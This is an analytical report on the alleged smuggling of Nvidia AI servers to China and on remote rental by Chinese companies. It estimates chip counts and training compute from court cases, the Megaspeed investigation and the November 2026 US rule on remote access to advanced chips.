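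Super Micro is not a defendant, as the company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), released the day the charges became public. Its chief executive says the accused deceived the company too. Its independent directors began an investigation in April, and according to Tom's Hardware the company has since dismissed several employees.

Sun's plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed and that he took part in it. Prosecutors still have to prove Liaw's role, and the dollar figures come from them.

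### From dollars to chips

The charges give the servers' value in dollars but not the number of chips they held. A separate case, against Greg Lui, owner of the Californian company Earthmade Computer, provides a price. In January 2024 Lui ordered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.614 million, or $282,000 each, according to Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges*. With eight chips in a server, that is about $35,000 per chip, including its share of the rest of the server.

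Epoch AI's midpoint price for an H100, plus 38% for the server, is $35,300, which suggests that Lui's servers held eight chips each. If they had held only four, he would have paid about $70,500 per chip, well above any reported price.

At Lui's price, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers with a total of 14,500 H100s. But prosecutors say that the diverted servers also included H200s and B200s. Adding the same 38% to Epoch AI's midpoint of $37,200 gives $51,300 per B200, so the money would buy only 9,900 of them. They would still supply far more computing power, because each B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. The table shows the all-H100 and all-B200 cases for both sums, and the training compute of a ninety-day run on all the chips at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

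| Value and chip | Servers | Chips | H100-equivalents | FLOP in ninety days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $510 million, all H100 | 1,800 | 14,500 | 14,500 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| $510 million, all B200 | 1,240 | 9,900 | 25,000 | 7.7 × 10^25 |
| $2.5 billion, all H100 | 8,900 | 71,000 | 71,000 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| $2.5 billion, all B200 | 6,100 | 49,000 | 122,000 | 3.8 × 10^26 |

The lower two rows are an upper limit on what Company-1 could have diverted, since they are calculated as if it kept nothing. Based on these rows, the August audit seems to have covered only about a quarter to a third of the servers Company-1 bought over the two years.

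The diverted servers may have cost more than half a million dollars each. In the Justice Department's announcement, an FBI official refers to "hundreds of servers", and if $510 million bought fewer than a thousand, the average price was above $510,000. I put little weight on this, because in the Manhattan prosecutors' version, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the same official says "significant quantities" instead.

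### What the chips could have trained

A run of 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP would be slightly larger than the one that produced Llama 3.1 405B and well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25. It is small by the standards of the largest developers, because a quarter of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could perform about thirty times as much computation in the same ninety days. With B200s, the ratio falls to about eighteen.

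All of this assumes that somebody gathered the chips in one cluster, which the charges give some reason to doubt. In their messages, the defendants discussed the "locations in China" where the servers would go, which suggests more than one destination. If ten buyers had shared the 14,500 H100s equally, each could have performed about 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP in ninety days and would have needed 200 days to reach the European threshold. A single cluster also needs fast connections between the servers, and its owner would have to give up using the chips for inference.

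On the other hand, Tom's Hardware reports that the servers went through a company in Thailand to Alibaba, one of China's largest internet companies. Alibaba denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware. If one company of that size received most of the servers, it is more plausible that they were used in a large cluster, though the company would have had many other uses for them.

Nvidia argues that diverted servers are a bad investment. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* quotes a spokesperson saying that the company provides no service or support for them. After Lui's arrest in October 2026, Nvidia again called smuggling "a losing proposition", according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Nvidia has an obvious interest in playing down the value of smuggled chips, but the lack of support could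 matter in a long training run. If a 100,000-chip cluster has a failure every half hour and failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a 14,500-chip cluster would have one about every three and a half hours, or some 600 in ninety days.

Engineers could work around many of these failures with spare servers and local repairs, though this would take time. If the delays cut utilisation from 40% to 20%, the H100 run would total about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is half the original estimate but still a large training run.

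### Four other cases

Lui's own case is the next largest. Federal agents arrested him on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) quotes an FBI official as saying that he allegedly sold them to the Chinese government. At the price of his January 2024 order, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s, although he is also accused of exporting the older A100. He has not been convicted.

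Lui allegedly told manufacturers that the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, to which this hardware could be exported without a US licence. The packing list for the 27 servers accurately showed a shipment from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, an alleged co-conspirator emailed a Malaysian official to say that all 27 had gone on to China. Prosecutors also cite bank records showing that Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipment companies based in Malaysia.

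In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Licensing gives officials a chance to question orders before the servers leave, but they will still depend heavily on what the buyer tells them.

Operation Gatekeeper, a Houston-based investigation, has led to convictions. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling after buying or trying to buy $160.8 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million of chips reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. That is roughly 1,400 to 2,000 chips, depending on whether the price included a share of a server. Investigators seized more than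 $50 million of chips across the operation, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*.

Hsu falsified the description of the goods as well as their destination. His shipping papers listed items such as adapter cards, so a search of export records for AI chips would not have found the shipments. In a related scheme, workers at a New Jersey warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with a nonexistent company's. The money was harder to disguise. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that Hao Global had almost no assets of its own and that prosecutors traced more than $50 million in wire transfers to companies and individuals with ties to China.

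Prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, charged four people with conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. They allege that a company called Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal, bought chips bound for China. A seller might have stopped the sale without inspecting anything, by asking why an estate agency wanted data-centre chips.

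Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, have counted servers, so their figure doesn't need to be converted from dollars. In August 2026 they indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, EconoTimes reports. At eight chips each, the 74 servers would hold 592 chips, or about 1,500 H100-equivalents if a B300 is about as fast as a B200. If the other 56 servers stayed at the locations listed in the paperwork, an inspector could have found dozens of working machines and wrongly concluded that the whole order was there.

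### How much smuggling never reaches a court

Court cases give a minimum for smuggling, because prosecutors charge only what they have discovered and think they can prove. The cases with known volumes add up to about 26,000 H100-equivalents if we count only the $510 million of H100 servers from the Super Micro case. The total is about 134,000 if Company-1 bought only B200s and sent them all to China.

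Epoch AI estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The highest total from the prosecutions is less than half the low end of that range. Either most smuggled chips were not part of these cases, or Epoch AI's estimate is too high, and the court records are not enough to determine which.

Without smuggled chips, China's estimated share of the world's computing power was just over 5% at the end of 2025. Adding the 26,000 chips from the cases would hardly change it. Adding Epoch AI's range would raise it to between 6.5% and 13%, and the same number of chips would have to be subtracted from other countries' totals.

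## Megaspeed and Singapore: where chips are sold and where they are used

Sales figures can attribute chips to the wrong country even when nobody has falsified anything. In November 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*.

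The 22% comes from Nvidia's accounts for the quarter that ended on 27 July 2025. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO probe and Singapore ties* reports that customers with a billing address in Singapore brought in about $10.2 billion. At the midpoint price of a B200, that would buy 274,000 chips, or about 685,000 H100-equivalents. The true number was lower, because some of the revenue came from networking equipment and other products. Still, an analyst who took the table to show where chips are used might have credited Singapore, from one quarter's sales, with more computing power than xAI owned at the end of that year.

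Wong's 1% is probably a share of Nvidia's worldwide sales, not of the chips billed to Singapore. In February 2025, another Singaporean minister said that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's overall revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek GPU smuggling probe*. If so, Singapore received at most about $460 million of hardware in the July quarter.

### Four locations for one server

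Suppose a company in Singapore pays for a server, a carrier delivers it to Malaysia, it runs in a data centre in Johor, and engineers in Hangzhou use it. Someone looking for the server could reasonably name any of these places, depending on which record they checked.

| Location | Record that gives it | Singapore's share |
|---|---|---|
| Where Nvidia sends the bill | Nvidia's revenue table, until mid-2025 | 22% of revenue |
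| Where the carrier delivers the goods | Shipping papers and customs declarations | Under 1% of revenue |
| Where the chips stand | Data-centre inventories and inspections | About 1% of chips |
| Where the user sits | The cloud provider's customer records | No figure from Nvidia or Wong |

Most of the gap between 22% and 1% seems to have an innocent explanation. Nvidia says that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices, and that US-based customers placed the orders behind more than 99% of the July quarter's Singapore revenue from export-controlled data-centre products. Smugglers could still have placed some of the remaining orders, which were worth up to about $100 million (1% of $10.2 billion), enough for some 2,800 H100s at server prices.

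The 99% figure is also less reassuring because Nvidia's direct customer is often a server maker. IBTimes UK's *Almost Always Shipped Elsewhere* reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the US investigation, bought from Aivres Systems, a US supplier with ownership links to the Chinese server maker Inspur. If Nvidia sold the chips to such a supplier, it could accurately have recorded an American customer wherever the servers ended up.

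Since the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia has sorted revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters instead of by billing address. Headquarters location is not one of the four places in the table. It doesn't show where the chips go, since sales to an American company for servers in Johor now count as American revenue. IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that the change helps shareholders understand where the chips go. He also told a senator that Singapore's share "has never been 22 percent", which is true of deliveries but not of the revenue Nvidia reported.

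Singapore disappeared from the table a few months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and several senators suspect a connection. Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, thinks public information cannot show whether there is one, according to UA.News' *Nvidia removes Singapore from geographic reporting*. The new table is no better than the old one for working out where chips are.

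### What Megaspeed bought and who controlled it

Megaspeed International rents out computing power. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road, which has state investors, created Megaspeed as an offshore unit in 2023. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in South-east Asia.

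Published figures for Megaspeed's purchases range from $2 billion to $13.3 billion, mainly because they count different things. The $2 billion is what Megaspeed had committed, as of 2024, to spend over a year. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. The $13.3 billion is the sum of 110 internal approvals and transactions that Reuters reviewed. It includes overlapping commitments and deals that Megaspeed may never have completed.

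The import figure is the best of the three for counting chips, because it describes goods that crossed a border. At the server prices used for the Super Micro case, $4.6 billion would buy about 130,000 H100s, or 90,000 B200s with the computing power of 224,000 H100s. Training on all of them for 90 days, at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, would use between 4 × 10^26 and 7 × 10^26 FLOP, or ten to seventeen times the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Megaspeed's records cover projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, so the chips probably never ran as a single cluster.

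Who controls Megaspeed matters legally as well as statistically. Since 2023, US rules have restricted sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even when the chips go to a data centre abroad. If US officials concluded that Megaspeed was a Chinese company, its purchases would have needed licences even if every server had stayed in Malaysia. On paper, its parent is Swiftdata, another Singapore company. Nvidia at first denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. It had approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of the company's creation, which left little time to check its ownership.

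### Renting to Alibaba's subsidiary

Some of Megaspeed's largest recorded deals were rentals to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. According to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*, Apex pays a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems in one entry and orders 440 systems with Blackwell chips for $1.52 billion in another. Both entries amended an existing agreement to supply computing power from data centres abroad.

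The number of chips in each system can be inferred from its price, which is about $3.45 million in both entries. If each system had eight chips, the price per chip would be $430,000, more than eight times the estimated price of a B200 with its share of a server. With 72 chips, as in Nvidia's large Blackwell racks, the price per chip would be $48,000, which is close to that estimate. The systems were therefore almost certainly 72-chip racks. Together the two entries cover 1,055 racks with 76,000 chips, or about 190,000 H100-equivalents. If the 615 racks already include the 440, the total falls to about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

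Renting of this kind was generally lawful at the time. For more than two years, companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips without a US licence, and Chinese companies could rent them remotely to train models, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. The United States closed much of this gap only in November 2026, with new licence rules. If Alibaba's engineers had used Apex's racks from China before then, that alone would not show that anybody broke the export controls. The documents do not identify the users, though, or establish that anybody in China had access.

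Lawful rental can distort a count of chips as much as smuggling does. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. If so, an analyst who correctly counted every chip inside China would have to add a third to their combined capacity to get the total available to Chinese companies.

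### Restricted chips in Shanghai

A separate allegation, that Megaspeed's servers physically moved to China, has weaker public evidence. The most specific evidence comes from loan documents for a Shanghai data centre. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg's reporters obtained the documents. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a rack as collateral and given its serial number. Using a public warranty database, the reporters matched the number to a 72-chip GB300 rack made by Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer.

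Loan papers are more useful than export papers here because a borrower has to convince the bank that the hardware exists, while a smuggler has to hide it from customs. Borrowers can exaggerate, but a serial number that matches the right model makes it less likely that they made the hardware up. The serial number does not show how the rack reached Shanghai, and Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it.

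A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, reported a GB200 server and 32 H200 servers at the site. Customs records show that in May 2025 the company received $11 million of goods by air from Malaysia. The shipping papers listed them as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers. The unit price of $264,108 is also close to the $282,000 that Greg Lui allegedly paid for each of his H100 servers. At that price, the shipment would have contained about 42 machines.

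Both companies have links to Megaspeed. Shuoyao describes itself as one of Megaspeed's service providers, and 7Road acquired a sixth of Kezhan in 2024. That year Megaspeed showed investors an image of the Shanghai project and presented it as its largest data centre, without naming the country. But Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the site, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

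The rack, the 32 servers and the May shipment total fewer than 800 H100-equivalents if each server held eight chips, which is less than 1% of what Megaspeed's affiliates imported. Some of the 32 servers may be counted twice, because they may have been part of the May shipment. The filings cover only hardware used as collateral, so they give a minimum for the site.

The news site The Information reported that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary moved at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. At server prices, that would be 212,000 H100s, more than in all the prosecutions in the previous section combined. The $7.5 billion is also well above the $4.6 billion of imports that Bloomberg could find. Both reports can be right only if Megaspeed imported far more than Bloomberg's minimum, so an analyst would need shipping records that support the higher figure before subtracting that many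 chips from Malaysia's total.

### Singapore's investigation

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it can prosecute a buyer for lying about a purchase. In February 2025, its police and customs service began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies over possible false declarations about servers, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone somewhere else.

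A declaration made in Singapore could show where the companies had said the servers would go, but the police needed records from the countries the servers came from and ended up in. They asked Super Micro, the server maker in the American smuggling case, for records and say it gave limited cooperation. In July 2025 they asked the US authorities for help with the company, and repeated the request several times from September. By November 2026 they had still received little help.

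Malaysia's government was also waiting for proof that tenants of Malaysian data centres had re-exported chips. Its trade minister said that month that nobody had yet provided it, and that the government would need to see the shipping manifests before acting, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Malaysia is investigating Megaspeed's local unit.

In February 2026 the Singapore police concluded that they had insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence in connection with the declarations. They found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. The conclusion about Huang does not clear Megaspeed,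 and it is weak evidence of where the servers are, because the police lacked much of the foreign evidence they had asked for.

### The checks of June 2025

US officials had opened their own investigation in 2024, and in May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). On 24 June, Bureau of Industry and Security officials visited Megaspeed for a post-shipment verification, which checks that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. The visit was voluntary, and Alice Huang was present.

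Wong's government says the officials checked goods, documents and compliance with the declared end use. Neither Wong nor the ministry has said how many servers the officials saw or what they concluded. Wong cited the visit as an example of a check that Singapore had facilitated on its own territory, but the servers in the police investigation had gone to Malaysia. If the officials stayed in Singapore, they could have compared invoices, shipping papers and contracts but could not have seen those servers.

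Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. According to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*, Huang testified that the decision came after Nvidia employees visited a Megaspeed data centre where some of the staff did not want them to examine the systems. The staff may have been hiding missing chips, or they may have been protecting customers' data, which cloud companies have ordinary reasons to keep from suppliers. Their objection justifies suspicion, but an analyst can't use it to work out how many chips are missing.

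It does make Nvidia's later assurances harder to accept. In November 2025 Huang told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Asked about this under oath a year later, he said Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren saying that Huang had also claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. To test such a count, an outsider would need its date, the sites it covered and the chips' serial numbers.

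Jensen Huang's personal assurances deserve extra caution because he has said he was having an affair with Alice Huang during this period. US officials suspect her of working with Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies, but even if she did, that would not show where any server went. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that he resigned on 12 November 2026 and that Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, so he was chief executive when he testified in December.

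### The blacklisting and the replies

On the day of Huang's reinstatement, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them controlled American technology, which officials will normally refuse. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that the department cited a "significant risk" that the companies could divert advanced computing products. A risk of diversion is easier to establish than diversion itself, so the listing is weak evidence about where the existing chips are.

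The listing came seventeen months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. It restricts new hardware and spare parts but does not remove the servers Megaspeed already has. Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal* points out that the listing does not ban all business with the company.

Megaspeed says that it complies with US export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. It has hired an American law firm to review its compliance and make a full inventory of its chips. Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will challenge the listing.

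Nvidia says it complies with the law and is cooperating with the congressional inquiries. In his opening statement to the Senate, Huang said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending or would send them on to China, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). That could be true even if many customers were diverting chips, because it only concerns what Nvidia believed. At the same hearing, he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but blamed companies several sales removed from Nvidia.

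### What one inspection can establish

Suppose a company has imported 10,000 servers, and an inspector visits in June, switches on 6,000 of them and records their serial numbers. This shows that at least 6,000 were there that day. The other 4,000 could be at another site, in a warehouse, with a new owner or in China. To know that 4,000 are unaccounted for, the inspector needs a reliable total for purchases, which for Megaspeed means combining Nvidia's records with those of every server maker that supplied it. Without serial numbers, counts at two sites on different days could include the same servers twice.

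An inspection's count also goes out of date. Megaspeed's affiliates imported an average of about $140 million of hardware a month between early 2023 and November 2025, the equivalent of about 4,000 H100s. At that rate, a perfect count would be 4,000 chips short after a month even if no server had moved. Servers can also be moved, as the air shipment from Malaysia to Shanghai shows. If inspections were a year apart and a company sent its servers away the day after one, the new user would have time for four ninety-day training runs before the next.

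Inspecting servers can show where chips are, but not who is using them remotely. If Megaspeed had installed all 1,055 of Apex's racks in Malaysia as declared, and Alibaba's engineers were using them from China, an inspector would correctly report that no chips had been diverted. Chinese companies would still have the use of another 190,000 H100-equivalents, equal to almost a fifth of what they owned at the end of 2025. The evidence of that use would be in Megaspeed's rental contracts and login records.

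## The US rule of November 2026 on renting chips remotely

A company that rents out chips knows more about their use than the manufacturer or a visiting inspector does. It records the customer's name, chips and hours for billing, and it can also measure how much data the chips exchange with one another and how much enters and leaves the building. During a large training run, chips exchange data constantly but send little outside, whereas a chatbot service has steady traffic with its users.

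Suppose an invoice shows 2,000 H100s rented for sixty days. That is 2.9 million chip-hours, or about 4 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips run at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. The upper limit, at 60% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The invoice does not show which figure is closer, or whether the customer trained anything. Providers generally promise not to look at their customers' data and programs, so they often don't know what model a customer is working on or why. They also may not know who benefits, because a customer that lets another company use all its chips gets the same invoice as one that uses them itself.

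### Know-your-customer checks

Banks must identify their customers and those customers' owners, which makes it harder to move money through a front company. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed similar checks for cloud providers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Under their scheme, providers would check customers who rented enough computing power for frontier AI and report high-risk cases to the government. One advantage is that a provider can cut off a customer's access immediately, which an exporter cannot do after shipping a chip.

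Heim and other colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), proposing that providers also keep records for regulators, verify customers' claims about their work and help enforce the rules.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a narrower version. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and those customers' ultimate owners, and make sure foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers' transactions that could result in training a large AI model useful for malicious hacking. The reporting duty came from President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023. His administration left office without finalising the proposal, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

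Customer checks then returned as part of the export controls. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began licensing H200 sales to China. One condition, set out in the Federal Register, was that the recipient screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. This applied to chips going to China, so Chinese companies that rented chips in Malaysia or Singapore were still largely outside the rules.

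### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

Export law covers goods, software and technology. For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that renting out computing power involved none of these. The provider keeps the chip, and the customer receives only the results. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and calls it widely cited.

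The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, Singh reports from Nikkei Asia. Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. If remote access had supplied a quarter of their total capacity then, they would have been renting about 330,000 more abroad. Adding Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips to the domestic total raises the rented amount to between 430,000 and 870,000.

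These figures only illustrate the scale, because they apply a forecast for late 2026 to the chips of a year earlier. They are plausible, though, since the racks that Alibaba's subsidiary recorded ordering from Megaspeed would alone supply 111,000 to 190,000 H100-equivalents. For the share to reach a third, rented capacity would have to grow one and a half times as much as domestic capacity during 2027, which is much less likely if the new rule works.

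Evidence from the models does not show whether a company rented its chips or smuggled them. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies including Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Even if he is right, the chips could have been in China illegally or in a rented data centre abroad.

### The new licence requirement

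The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which applies while the public comments on it. It requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies from Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China (including Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country, so Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary is covered.

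The requirement can also apply to chips that stay where they are. If a data centre in Johor starts renting its existing servers to a Chinese company above the limit, the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer within Malaysia, and the operator needs a licence. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that American companies' data centres abroad are not exempt.

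But the rule governs exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to reach a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. The 2024 proposal, which dealt with American providers, would have covered such a customer. The 2026 rule deals mainly with computing power supplied from abroad.

A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to these companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, or face future export restrictions. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the deadline is 17 February 2027, and an application still pending then will not be enough. The rule does not define "significant volume". The law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) suggests it may be reasonable to expect the same limit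 that applies to new shipments.

### Working out the threshold

The rule sets that limit at an "aggregate TPP" of 12 million. The bureau calculates a chip's TPP, or total processing performance, by multiplying its speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Halving the bits doubles the speed and leaves the TPP the same, so a company cannot lower its total by declaring that it will use a different number format.

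Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of all the chips that the restricted customer can use. For H100s, the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

which agrees with the figure of about 750 that The Vanguard USA reports from TechCrunch. Blackwell chips in Nvidia's large racks score about 40,000 each, so the limit is 300 of them. Four racks of 72 would stay just below it, and a fifth would exceed it. The racks recorded for Alibaba's subsidiary would exceed it by a factor of 150 to 250.

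Because TPP is proportional to speed, 300 Blackwells and 760 H100s can do the same amount of training in the same time. The table shows how much training either group could do in ninety days, and how long it would need to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| Utilisation and number format | FLOP in ninety days | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 16-bit | 1.2 × 10^24 | 25 months |
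| 40%, 16-bit | 2.3 × 10^24 | 13 months |
| 40%, 8-bit | 4.7 × 10^24 | 6 months |
| 60%, 8-bit | 7.0 × 10^24 | 4 months |

Under typical conditions, a company that stayed just under the limit would need more than four years to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B. The limit therefore makes a frontier run on one rented cluster impractical. It still allows useful work, such as the stage of post-training that improved Tülu 405B, which would take about half an hour on these chips at 40% utilisation.

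WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export low-volume orders of more than twice that amount without a licence. The comparison is inexact, because the older limit applied to chips shipped and the new one applies to chips that a restricted company can use.

The limit also doesn't depend on how long the chips are rented. A company that rents 800 H100s for a week exceeds it, while one that rents 700 for two years does not. At 40% utilisation, the first could perform about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP and the second 1.7 × 10^25, some ninety times as much. To limit training compute, regulators would have to count chip-hours instead.

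The limit also does not distinguish training from inference. A Chinese company that rents 2,000 chips needs a licensed data centre whether it uses them to train a model or to answer customers' questions. If the bureau's licence files ever become public, as some of its H200 files did in November, they will show how much capacity Chinese companies could use, but an analyst who treated every licence as a training run would count far too many runs.

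### Hidden owners

To apply the limit, a supplier has to know who the data centre's customers are and who controls them. The rule requires suppliers to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether it looks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) observes that control here seems to mean more than formal ownership. A Chinese company that ran a Singaporean firm through a trusted individual, with no shares in its own name, could still count as controlling it.

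Suppliers also can't protect themselves by not asking. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier must resolve this "red flag" before the sale goes ahead. Otherwise the bureau will presume that the supplier knew about the prohibited use. If the rule required proof of knowledge, a server maker would be safer with a customer that told it nothing.

The rule is much less effective against a data centre that gives a complete but false answer, because Nvidia or a server maker would usually be checking papers that came from the customer. A front company could supply a list of shareholders as convincing as the false leases alleged in the Super Micro case. The checks would still create documents that investigators could later compare with bank transfers and login records, and would expose more people to prosecution for lying.

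The bureau also claims that the 2023 restriction on sales to companies headquartered in China already covered some rentals. According to the new rule's preamble, that restriction has always applied to chips bought on such a company's behalf, and to chips for a data centre where the company would use more than half of the computing power remotely. The bureau advises companies that broke the restriction to disclose the violation. The firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the bureau's claims about past deployments "contestable".

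If the bureau is right, some of the large rentals the industry considered lawful may have depended on unlawful exports. The older test also covers different cases from the new one. A Chinese company renting 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data centre would be the centre's main user but would stay below the 12 million limit. If it rented 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a large data centre, it would exceed the limit while using only 1% of the capacity.

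### Customers of customers

A Chinese company could also have someone else rent the chips. A start-up in Tokyo might rent them, train a model and hand over the finished parameters, so that no Chinese company appears in the provider's records. Under the bureau's preamble, providing computing power "for" a Chinese company includes renting it to another customer that trains models for that company, takes part in training them or provides models to it.

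The last of these could be very broad. Suppose an AI company in Singapore rents 5,000 H100s to run a chatbot, and one of its thousand customers is the local branch of a Chinese bank. The AI company is providing a model to a Chinese company, but the bank may account for only a few chips' worth of use. The cloud provider would need to know that the bank was a customer and decide how much of the 5,000 to attribute to it, and would be unlikely to manage this from its own billing records.

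Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that providers may have to amend their contracts to get such information. An honest customer could comply, though it might object to handing over its client list. A customer working secretly for a Chinese company would leave that company off the list, and the provider would be unlikely to notice unless payments or logins revealed the connection.

### Capacity spread over several data centres

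A company could stay under the limit at each site by renting chips at several. To prevent this, the rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. The link can be digital, so two buildings in different countries may count together. This works fairly well when a provider runs several sites as a single cloud, because it has the records for all of them.

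The rule works less well when the providers are unrelated. If a company rented 700 H100s from each of five providers, no provider would exceed the limit, yet together the 3,500 chips could perform about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days at 40% utilisation. If the customer connected the sites itself, it might create the kind of link that the rule describes, but each provider would see only its own part. The rule does not set up a central register where anyone could add up the five rentals.

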